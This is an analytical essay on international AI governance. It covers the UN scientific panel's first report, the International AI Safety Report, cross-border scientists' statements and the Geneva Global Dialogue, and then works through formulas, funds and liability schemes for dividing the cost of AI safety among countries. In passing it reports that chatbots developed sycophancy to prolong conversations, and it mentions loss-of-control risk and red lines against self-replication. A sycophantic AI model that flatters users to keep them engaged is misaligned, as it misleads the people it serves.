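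Its wording is also inconsistent about who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, approves of a sentence that traces harm to "design and deployment decisions", but he thinks the report as a whole hides such decisions. His criticism has some merit. In one passage, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, without mentioning the companies that trained them. Elsewhere it calls AI's persuasiveness "engineered, not inevitable". The second description much more directly supports placing the burden of safety on developers.

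### Which disagreements it records

The panel's task includes documenting disagreement among scientists. Diplomats and experts discussed how to do this at a UN Foundation meeting a week before the appointments. The meeting summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026), recommends making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them. It warns against claiming too much or too little, since claiming too little can paralyse governments.

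The panel meets this standard best in economics. It reports a relative decline of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in American occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data that show almost no effect. Forecasts differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

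A footnote describes a survey that may explain part of this disagreement. Researchers asked economists, AI specialists, policy professionals and superforecasters to predict productivity under several scenarios for AI progress. Most of the disagreement was within scenarios, because experts who assumed the same progress still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. At the launch, however, Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of where AI is going, according to the United Nations transcript. The survey is better evidence than his impression. If its finding is right, a forum on jobs would learn more from studying how firms hire and reorganise than from another argument about how capable AI will become.

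The panel records much less disagreement about loss of control. It says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that the risk grows as systems gain independence. It gives no probability of catastrophe and does not present the arguments of experts who think catastrophe is very unlikely. Both the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate could accept that AI "may" lead to catastrophe, so forty scientists can agree on that wording and still disagree about how worried a government should be.

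It is also unclear how fully the panel's members agreed. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point. The report has no dissenting notes, so readers cannot tell which findings, if any, a member rejected. Before the panel began, the British representative had asked its members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it. The report describes their meetings but contains no such procedure.

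### What it leaves out

The resolution excludes military AI, which gives states one of their strongest motives to race. The panel also treats military uses of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate. It considers misuse by criminals and terrorists, but says scientists still poorly understand how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It also lacks evidence on the environmental harm AI causes and on whether existing rules work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their effects are rarely measured.

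Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomes the panel's report but lists subjects that need more work, including export controls on chips, liability for damage caused by AI agents, and ways for countries to verify each other's promises. The United States and China have opposing interests on these subjects, and export controls would be hard to discuss without appearing to take a side.

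The panel also makes no recommendations, which surprised several reporters at the launch. One pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that mixing "truth" with "preferences" distorts the truth, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue.

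The separation is not as clean as he suggests. The panel writes that legal incentives "are needed" for safer chatbots and calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of platforms the "most urgent" change in governance. Both are effectively recommendations, and both would put a burden on technology companies. But the panel does not estimate what any measure would cost or say who should pay. It notes only that a global fund for AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, "may help" poorer countries. Negotiators therefore get an account of what causes the danger but no guidance on who should bear the cost of safety. The climate summary was left in roughly the same state after Berlin.

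### The International AI Safety Report

An older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, covers fewer subjects in more depth. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UK government (2024) published an interim version the following May. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because AI changes quickly, the team also issued two short updates in October and November 2025. The report deals only with general-purpose AI and sorts its risks into misuse, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole.

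Bengio chairs this report too. A small team of writers drafts it with contributions from other specialists, and more than 100 experts took part in the second edition. About 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), nominate members of an advisory panel. The nominees can point out mistakes and omissions in drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to print, so no government has a veto.

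The report mostly handles dissent by describing the range of opinion. The 2025 edition, for example, states that some experts consider loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it has a modest probability but deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more informative than the UN panel's "may", but it leaves out how many experts hold each view and which underlying question divides them.

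China has taken part in the report, while Russia has had no nominee. The United States nominated an official to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one. This matters because most of the companies that would have to act on the findings are American. The report has still had an influence, and lawmakers can use its classification of risks even if their government has not endorsed it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of policy experts at which participants noted that the report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. They also discussed California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw on the report.

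Participants at the same meeting saw the two assessments as converging on a common set of risks. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Bengio leads both and the UN panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including on the limits of safety testing and on misaligned AI. The UN panel does add people the other process might not have reached, including specialists in agriculture, health and African languages, and much of its material on those subjects is its own.

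### Statements that scientists write for themselves

Scientists can also agree on what causes the danger before governments ask them to. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and Western countries, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A few dozen people meet for several days and sign a short statement.

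They have been more willing than the official panels to say who should act. At their first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, although the damage was minimal. In Venice in September 2024, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it.

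These scientists are the closest AI has to the epistemic communities that Haas described, because they agree across a political divide on what makes AI dangerous. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and people who reject a statement can decline to sign it. The statements therefore show that some eminent Chinese and Western scientists agree, but not how many of their colleagues disagree.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 came out of a meeting in Singapore a few weeks earlier. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of leading American companies and Chinese research institutes. They agreed on research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them after release. They argued that even rivals gain from sharing some safety research, much as competing aircraft makers gain from sharing information about accidents.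 Nobody had to delay or give up a product, which probably explains why so many competitors could agree.

### What the Global Dialogue did with the findings

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel published its report. Delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 3,000 people attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled an hour on the first morning for the panel to present its findings, followed by two hours of speeches by governments.

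The meeting did not vote on the findings or adopt any measures. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in their own name and identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first two. One is that AI has great promise as long as people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The other is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit. The panel had made almost the same argument about capacity and access, so its diagnosis of inequality evidently had support at the meeting.

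The panel's warnings about loss of control may have had less effect. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. No scientific report can settle this disagreement about priorities, because a government whose citizens lack access to good AI may believe everything the panel writes about loss of control and still want computers more urgently than safeguards.

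The great powers also used the UN process differently. China's representative had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The European Union's representative wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The panel's report is so broad that each of them could find support in it for their position.

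Some experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global rules, and thought the panel had helped move the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the talks abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until 2029. The resolution asks that session's co-chairs to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities among governments, a more demanding task that will better test whether the science changes anyone's position.

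### Speed, caution and the choice of experts

The UN panel has shown that an assessment need not take six years. Ressa said its members wrote the report in about a month and a half, but its data stop in May. The panel cites a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for a model that could use tools. Tool use may account for part of the difference. An annual report can't keep up with such figures, so it makes sense for the panel to publish short briefs on particular subjects and save its yearly report for findings that last longer.

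Writing a report quickly makes errors more likely. The summary of the UN report states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on economics puts the figure at roughly 60%, for the United States alone, and compares 2018 with 1940. A policymaker in Kenya who reads only the summary would mistake an American statistic for a global one. The error is minor, but outside reviewers catch errors like this, and the panel says its consultation with external experts is still to come.

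The second objection is that a text acceptable to everyone will be too mild. Ressa largely agreed, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A minimum that even the least worried members accept is useful in an argument with someone who dismisses the whole problem, but less useful for planning. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it well. Anyone who built a sea wall for 59 centimetres was treating that figure as an upper limit, which the IPCC had not intended. The AI panel could avoid this problem by printing the range of its members' estimates beside the sentence they all accept. Rosenberg and colleagues showed that people who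 disagree enormously will still give numerical estimates.

Removing government approval does not solve this problem, because the scientists then negotiate with one another. But while a delegate in Berlin could delete a chart because it might cost his country money, a scientist on the UN panel has promised to take no instructions from any government and has to persuade colleagues with evidence.

Whether the panel keeps that promise depends on its members, so much of the criticism concerns how they were chosen. The United States complained of a "nontransparent" selection, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The Secretary-General had drawn up the list from more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine abstained because it believed that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. In *The UN Scientific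 Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argue more generally that the panel's report does not establish how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

The panel can answer part of this. Its members have to disclose their interests, and a limit on how many can share a nationality prevents any country from dominating. The report names the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and a foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Excluding everyone with ties to industry would also do harm, because developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business, and his knowledge of computing infrastructure is presumably one reason he is on the panel. But the report does not include the members' disclosures, so readers cannot check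 whether a finding about cloud companies reflects a member's interests. The panel could fix this by adding a few pages.

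## Rules for dividing the cost of safety

The UN panel gave negotiators an account of what makes AI dangerous, but no estimate of what safety would cost and no way to divide that cost. They would first have to list the burdens, because a rule that suits one may not work for another. For example, a company can pay for its own tests, but the loss to a patient who waits longer for a drug that AI could have helped to find will not appear in any company's accounts.

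### What safety costs and who pays now

Nobody publishes a complete account of what AI safety costs. The figures in this table measure different things and cannot be added up.

| Burden | Available figure | Who carries it now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 1–3% of AI publications, by a 2024 estimate | Developers, governments and charitable foundations |
| Testing and monitoring | $1 billion over five years in Anthropic's contract with Accenture | Developers |
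| Compliance with regulation | €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, by a 2021 estimate | Companies that make or sell the system, and their customers |
| Delayed release | None published | The developer, its investors and customers who are waiting |
| Forgone benefits | No credible total | Patients, workers and others whom the technology would have helped |
| Restricted access | Nearly $600 billion over ten years for Europe to become independent | Countries without frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models |

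The research estimate comes from an article in *Science* by Bengio and other scientists, and is based on a count of papers, not money. The compliance estimate comes from a study done for the European Commission three years before the EU adopted its AI Act. The study also put the cost of setting up a quality management system at up to €330,000. A large company could easily pay that, but the cost could keep a small one out of the market.

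Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Customers did not wait long, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company that sells $50 billion of AI services a year and loses 2% of its sales for six weeks would give up about $115 million. If its customers buy from a rival instead, most of that money has only changed hands and society has lost little. When all developers delay together, as Amodei wants, none loses customers to the others, but everyone waits for the benefits.

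Restricted access is the hardest burden to price. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, the Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that Europe would have to spend close to $600 billion over a decade, or about 30% of the EU's budget for that period, to become independent in cloud computing and AI. Only part of this counts as a safety burden, since governments also restrict chips and models for commercial and military reasons. But it gives a rough idea of what a country would have to spend to replace foreign models if it lost access to them, and most countries could not afford that.

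### A good that people can use without paying for it

Developers currently pay for most testing, and they have reason to do too little of it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain this in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with the economic concept of a public good. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Safe AI systems benefit people everywhere, including those who paid nothing, but the company that did the safety work bears its cost alone.

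Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of four companies $4 million in accident costs. The test is worth developing because it saves $16 million in total, but no company will spend $10 million alone to save $4 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2.5 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead. Each would do better if the other three paid, so all four may wait and never develop the test. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out an exception. If one of the companies expected to save $12 million, it would pay for the whole test and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be in this position and pay for safety measures out of self-interest.

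The best way to divide the cost also depends on how individual efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Some goods depend on everyone's total effort. Shared standards for assessing AI are one example, and a country that contributes little weakens them a little.
- Others depend on the weakest link. If criminals can run a dangerous model from any country that lacks monitoring, rich countries gain more from paying for monitoring there than from improving their own.
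- A third group needs only one success. Once somebody finds a reliable way to verify that a model is safe, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to fund the most promising teams, wherever they work.

Much safety work does not fit the definition of a public good neatly, because a company can keep a method secret and has a motive to do so if the method also makes its models more capable. Better tools for understanding how a model works, for instance, help engineers both supervise it and improve it. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a public good can weaken the particular duty of the few companies and states that create the danger. The idea explains why someone has to organise payment, but not who should pay.

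### Five principles of fair payment

Payment by contribution to the risk is what environmental lawyers call the polluter pays principle. Of the five principles here, only this one gives payers a direct reason to behave better, because a developer that creates less danger owes less. It also fits the view of the experts in the MIT study, who held developers highly responsible for nearly every risk. But nobody can measure a contribution to a catastrophe that has not happened. Regulators would have to use a substitute such as computing power, and then a careful laboratory would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

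People can also pay according to the benefit they receive. It seems unfair for a company to keep the profits from a risky product while strangers bear the risk, and this principle would also apply to businesses that use AI heavily without developing any. But "benefit" is ambiguous. If it means profit from AI, rich companies and their customers would pay most of the cost. If it means protection from harm, those most exposed would pay the most, so a poor country with badly defended hospitals would be charged more because others had put it in more danger.

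The argument for dividing the cost by ability to pay is that the same payment requires a greater sacrifice from the poor. A rich government that spends another million dollars on safety may postpone road repairs, while a poor one may have to cut vaccinations. The principle is also practical, since statisticians already measure national income. Its weakness is that payments would not depend on conduct. Swiss citizens would each pay more than Americans because Switzerland has a higher income per person, although Swiss companies do not lead the race to build powerful models.

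Splitting the cost equally appeals to people who have extinction in mind, since everyone would lose the same thing. An equal split is also hard to manipulate. But people have to decide what to make equal. If each of the 193 UN member states pays the same amount, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, owes as much as India. If each person pays the same amount, the poorest pay the largest share of their income.

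The last principle is to exempt countries that are still developing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. It would be hard to justify charging them for dangers created in California, or slowing technology that might raise their incomes. The main difficulty is deciding when an exemption should end. China calls itself a developing country, but it has more AI computing power than any country except the United States.

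Negotiators can combine principles. For example, they could charge by contribution to the danger and exempt the poorest. Climate negotiators tried something close to that.

### Where the climate precedent fails

The 1992 UN climate convention includes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to protect the climate, but they owe different amounts because some have emitted more and some can afford more. Blomquist and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fear that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. They expect AI safety rules to raise a similar fear. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) proposes reviving the principle for the emissions that AI causes. Applying it to AI safety would go beyond that proposal.

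The convention put the principle into practice with a list of industrialised countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only countries on such a list had binding targets for cutting emissions. Earlier that year, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no target, became the world's largest emitter within about a decade. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle but had every country set its own target.

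Several features of climate change made the principle workable, and AI lacks most of them. Carbon dioxide that British factories emitted in 1900 still warms the planet, so a country's past emissions resemble a debt. The risk from AI is mostly in the future, and a retired model does no further harm unless its developer has published its files. Negotiators therefore have little history on which to base blame, and would have to charge companies for what they are doing now or plan to do.

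AI should be easier to regulate than greenhouse gas emissions because far fewer actors are involved in creating frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An agreement among a handful of companies and two governments could therefore cover most of the activity, though any one of them could wreck it by refusing to take part.

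The danger from computing power also depends on who uses it, unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same wherever it is emitted. One careless laboratory with 1% of the world's computing power could cause more harm than a careful one with 20%. This makes it risky to exempt countries from safety rules. If a poor country has no limits on training, developers may move their work there, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. Exempting poor countries from payment is much less dangerous. A fairer version of the principle for AI would therefore require every country to follow the same basic safety rules and have others pay for the poorest to do so.

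### Dividing 100 units

Suppose that protecting the world from AI risks costs 100 units in one year, and that the payers are the United States, China, the European Union and the rest of the world.

Computing power can serve as a proxy for contribution to the risk. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15%, the EU's at just under 5% and everyone else's at 5%. For income, *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* reports International Monetary Fund forecasts of $123.6 trillion for the world, $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China. Statistics Times (2026) gives $22.5 trillion for the EU from the same forecasts. UN and EU statisticians put the 2025 populations at about 347 million in the United States, 1,416 million in China, 450 million in the EU and 8.23 billion worldwide.

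Each party's bill under a single rule is 100 times its share. For a mix, let C, Y and P be its shares of computing power, income and population. With half the weight on computing power, three-tenths on income and one-fifth on population, the bill is

100 × (0.5 C + 0.3 Y + 0.2 P).

For the United States this is 100 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.257 + 0.2 × 0.042), or about 46.1 units. The rows below may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

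| Rule | United States | China | European Union | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Income | 25.7 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 39.3 |
| Population | 4.2 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 73.1 |
| Mix | 46.1 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 28.9 |

The United States would pay about eighteen times as much under the first rule as under the third, while China would pay between 15 and 17.2 units under all of them. On these figures, the dispute over which rule to use is mainly between the United States and the rest of the world. Moving a tenth of the weight from computing power to income would save the United States 4.9 units and cost the rest of the world 3.4, while China would pay only 0.2 more.

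If the 100 units were $100 billion, equal payments would come to about $12 for everyone on Earth. That $12 would take about eleven times as large a share of income from the average person in the rest of the world as from the average American. "Rest of the world" combines Japan with Malawi, and a real agreement would have to separate them. Exempting the poorest countries would add little to what the others pay. If the exempt countries earned a tenth of the world's income, the American bill under the income rule would rise from 25.7 to 28.6 units. Exempting China alone would raise it to 30.9.

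### What counts as a country's computing power

China's bill depends much more on how people measure computing power than on which rule they choose. The often-quoted shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China appear in a 2026 newsletter, but they match Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025 and so are older than they seem. The data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) extend to July 2025 and give 68.6% for the United States, 17.6% for China, 4.1% for the EU and 9.7% for everyone else. These data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figure is a lower bound.

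More recent estimates use other methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also estimated that China owned just over 5% of computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Under the same rule, China would therefore owe from about 5 to 18 units, depending on the estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. A levy on declared chips would give every country a reason to hide them.

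Dividing safety costs by location can also assign them to different parties than dividing them by ownership. Epoch AI's list of planned data centres includes a large campus in Abu Dhabi, which the local company G42 would build and operate with American partners. The United Arab Emirates would pay the campus's share under a location rule, but the Americans might pay much of it under an ownership rule. In Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI expected Oracle to lease a cluster and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Any of the three companies could argue that another should pay.

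Such projects could considerably change how the cost is divided. The Federal Reserve had too little information to include China, but its data for other countries show that those outside the United States and the EU have about 12% of existing capacity and 43% of the capacity planned by 2030. Many of the planned projects are tentative, and some may never be built. Even so, if countries support a levy on computing power today because Americans would pay it, they could be paying much more themselves in five years.

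Dividing the cost by income involves a similar choice. The United States and the EU account for 44% of the world economy at market exchange rates, but 28% after adjusting for what money buys in each country, according to Statistics Times. A negotiator could therefore accept the income rule and still cut the US and EU's joint bill by more than a third by insisting on the adjustment.

### How the diagnosis selects the rule

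The weights in the mix above have no justification. A forum could derive better ones from its diagnosis of what causes the danger, because different causes require different measures, and different parties are suited to pay for them.

| What mainly produces the danger | What the money should buy | Fitting rule | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race among developers | Inspections and slower training | Contribution, by computing power or research spending | Leading developers, most of them American |
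| Criminals who misuse models | Vetting of customers, secure models | Contribution and benefit | Developers and companies that profit from selling access |
| Hospitals and utilities with weak defences | Repairs, trained staff and backup systems | Ability to pay | Taxpayers in rich countries |
| Rivalry between states | Verification and mutual restraint | A negotiated payment | States that gain most from the other side's restraint |

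Suppose a forum attributes 60% of the danger to frontier development and 40% to weak defences. It could then divide a cost of 100 units by charging 60 in proportion to computing power and 40 in proportion to income. The United States would owe 55.3 units, China 15.7, the EU 10.3 and the rest of the world 18.7. If new evidence persuaded the members that weak defences mattered more, the American share would fall without their having to renegotiate the principle.

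This procedure assumes that the causes operate separately, which is often false. The blackout required both a capable model and an open flaw, so no fact determines that the model was 60% of the cause. The percentages would instead reflect how much the forum wants to spend on each point of intervention. Negotiators can also choose the diagnosis that gives them the smallest bill, and even sincere people tend to underestimate their own fair share. The forum would therefore be wise to settle the causal percentages before anyone calculates the bills, although experienced delegates would probably work out their bills in their heads anyway.

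### Rules that already collect money

The Montreal Protocol, which Miailhe recommends as a precedent for AI, needed money as well as evidence to bring in poorer countries. India and China stayed out until richer governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $3 million on machines that work without the banned chemicals. If it would have spent $1 million on new machines anyway, and the switch saves it $500,000, the fund would pay $1.5 million.

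Seven donor governments and seven recipient governments sit on the ozone fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the donors and most of the recipients, so neither side can impose a decision on the other. Governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. That is small by the AI industry's standards. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports that American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure. One per cent of that spending is more than four times the fund's three-year budget.

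A similar fund could pay a hospital's extra costs when safety rules require it to buy vetted access to a model or hire security staff. It would work less well as compensation for delay. The factory could still make refrigerators because chemists had found substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a country that has to wait for a more capable model has no substitute. Nobody can calculate the extra cost without knowing what the model would have achieved.

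Donors to the ozone fund divide its cost by the UN scale of assessments, which the General Assembly revises every three years for the UN's regular budget. The scale starts with each country's share of world income, averaged over several years, less a deduction for heavy foreign debt. A country whose income per person is below the world average then gets a discount equal to 80% of the percentage shortfall, so a country at half the average gets 40% off. Countries above the average make up the difference. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

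For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum and China pays 20%. India pays about 1.1%, although it produces 3.6% of the world's income. China's share was only about 1% in 2000 and rose with its income, without any dispute over whether it still counted as a developing country. This is a great advantage over the fixed list in the climate convention. For peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council also pay a surcharge because of their special responsibility for peace, which raises the American rate to about 26% and the Chinese rate to nearly 24%. An AI fund could likewise add a surcharge to the ordinary scale for states that host frontier laboratories.

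A country may not pay the contribution calculated for it. At the start of 2026, the United States owed the UN's regular budget roughly $2 billion. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal two years' contributions, but that is a weak threat to a country with a veto in the Security Council.

Another approach is to have companies spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. Bengio and others proposed at least a third in the Science article, in line with the statement scientists signed at Ditchley Park. Nobody has to transfer money to a rival or an international body, and safety spending rises as companies' research budgets grow. But companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported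 that the team had never received that share.

An inspector would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Tests for dangerous abilities, plans for responding to incidents and ways to shut a system down are fairly easy to classify. Work on alignment or reliability often improves the product as well, so a company could meet its quota by relabelling research it would have done anyway. A safer rule would count only work that outsiders can check and require companies to publish most of the results.

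### Paying countries for restraint

A country may refuse to share a burden unless it gets something in return. One possible return is benefit sharing, which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits. Supporters may want to reduce poverty, help countries control their own technology, or win allies. They may also make access conditional on following safety rules. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

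Suppose a government values its freedom to train powerful models without inspection at $2 billion, and other countries value its restraint at $5 billion. Any payment between those sums leaves both sides better off, so the other countries offer access to their models worth $3 billion. But the government suspects there is a 40% chance that they will cut off access once it has closed its own programme. The offer is then worth 0.6 × $3 billion, or $1.8 billion, which is less than $2 billion, so the government should refuse. The other countries would have to offer more or make a promise they could not easily break.

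The form of payment determines how serious this problem is. Dennis and colleagues describe three forms: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

Resources such as chips, data and training help a country most if it wants to become independent, but they could also help it build the dangerous systems that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Access through a company's servers is safer because the company can watch for misuse, but the company can also stop the service. If the company publishes the model's files instead, the recipient no longer depends on it, but criminals can also download the files, and the company cannot cut them off. Money creates less dependence on a particular model and gives away no dangerous ability, so it seems the best payment for restraint. One proposal, the windfall clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of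 any extraordinary profits. But a country that cannot buy advanced chips at any price may find money a poor substitute.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that such bargains will reduce inequality. They compare AI with global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the promised benefits, such as products for use in pandemics. They expect the United States and China to use AI like foreign aid, to win influence, and think recipients could become more dependent as a result. Dennis and colleagues share part of this concern, noting that a powerful state could threaten to withdraw benefits to force a weaker one into policies against its interests. They add that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the technology anyway, and popular chatbots were already available in most countries when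 they wrote.

The criticism applies most strongly to access that one supplier can withdraw. A recipient with several suppliers, or with something the supplier needs, is in a better position. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as an example, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market and could bargain for help building its own systems as well as for access. Smaller countries could bargain together or share the cost of an alternative. Miailhe proposes in The Korea Times that middle powers pool their research institutes and computing budgets, an idea some call a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory.

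*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining redistribution of economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Negotiating these together makes sense because the countries that give up access are often the ones that most need the gains. But the limits can take effect at once, while training engineers and building infrastructure takes years, so recipients would be wise to ask for some of the benefits before accepting the limits.

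### Paying people after the harm

Prevention will sometimes fail, and somebody then has to pay the victims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, especially when the harm crosses borders. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes anything. Ordinary liability law also often requires victims to prove that somebody was careless, which is very hard when even the developer cannot explain why its model produced an answer.

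Tran discusses two ways around this problem. Under strict liability, whoever is liable pays for the harm even if they were careful. With a pooled fund, many parties contribute in advance or agree to contribute after an accident, and victims do not have to work out which company in a long chain was at fault.

American nuclear law combines individual and shared liability. Operators carry $500 million of insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. In an AI version with ten developers, an accident that caused $6 billion of damage might first use up the responsible company's $1 billion of insurance. All ten would then split the remaining $5 billion, paying $500 million each. Careful developers would resent paying for a careless one, but they would have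 a strong reason to inspect each other and to exclude any company that refused inspection.

People could support such a fund without agreeing on the size of the risk, just as they could support a promise to pause if evaluators find a dangerous ability, because a sceptic who expects no serious accident also expects to pay almost nothing under the second part of the scheme. The source of the contributions still matters, because if taxpayers guarantee the fund, they are insuring a private industry. Tran questions whether public money should support a technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

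Compensation works best when people can identify the victims and count the losses, as with fraud or a blackout. Tran expects private insurers to cover many of the simpler cases. Harm to a whole society, such as a gradual loss of trust in information, has no obvious claimants. A very large disaster could bankrupt the companies that were supposed to contribute, which gives them little reason to worry about damage beyond their assets. For risks of that size, developers would have to deposit the money beforehand or spend it on prevention, and the sceptic would again have to pay for a danger he does not believe in.

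## Experiments on agreeing to share a cost

Delegates who work out what each formula would cost them before choosing one may sincerely come to believe that the cheapest for them is the fairest. Economists and psychologists have tested this by having volunteers argue over a lawsuit, choose rules for dividing income, or pool small sums of money against a shared danger. Hardly any of these experiments concern AI, so they are evidence by analogy, and governments and AI companies may behave differently from the volunteers.

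### A different fair amount for each side

The bias appears even when only a few dollars are at stake. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study in which people heard that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and had to say what someone else should get for ten hours. The average answer was $30.29 among people who had worked the seven hours themselves and $35.24 among those who had worked the ten.

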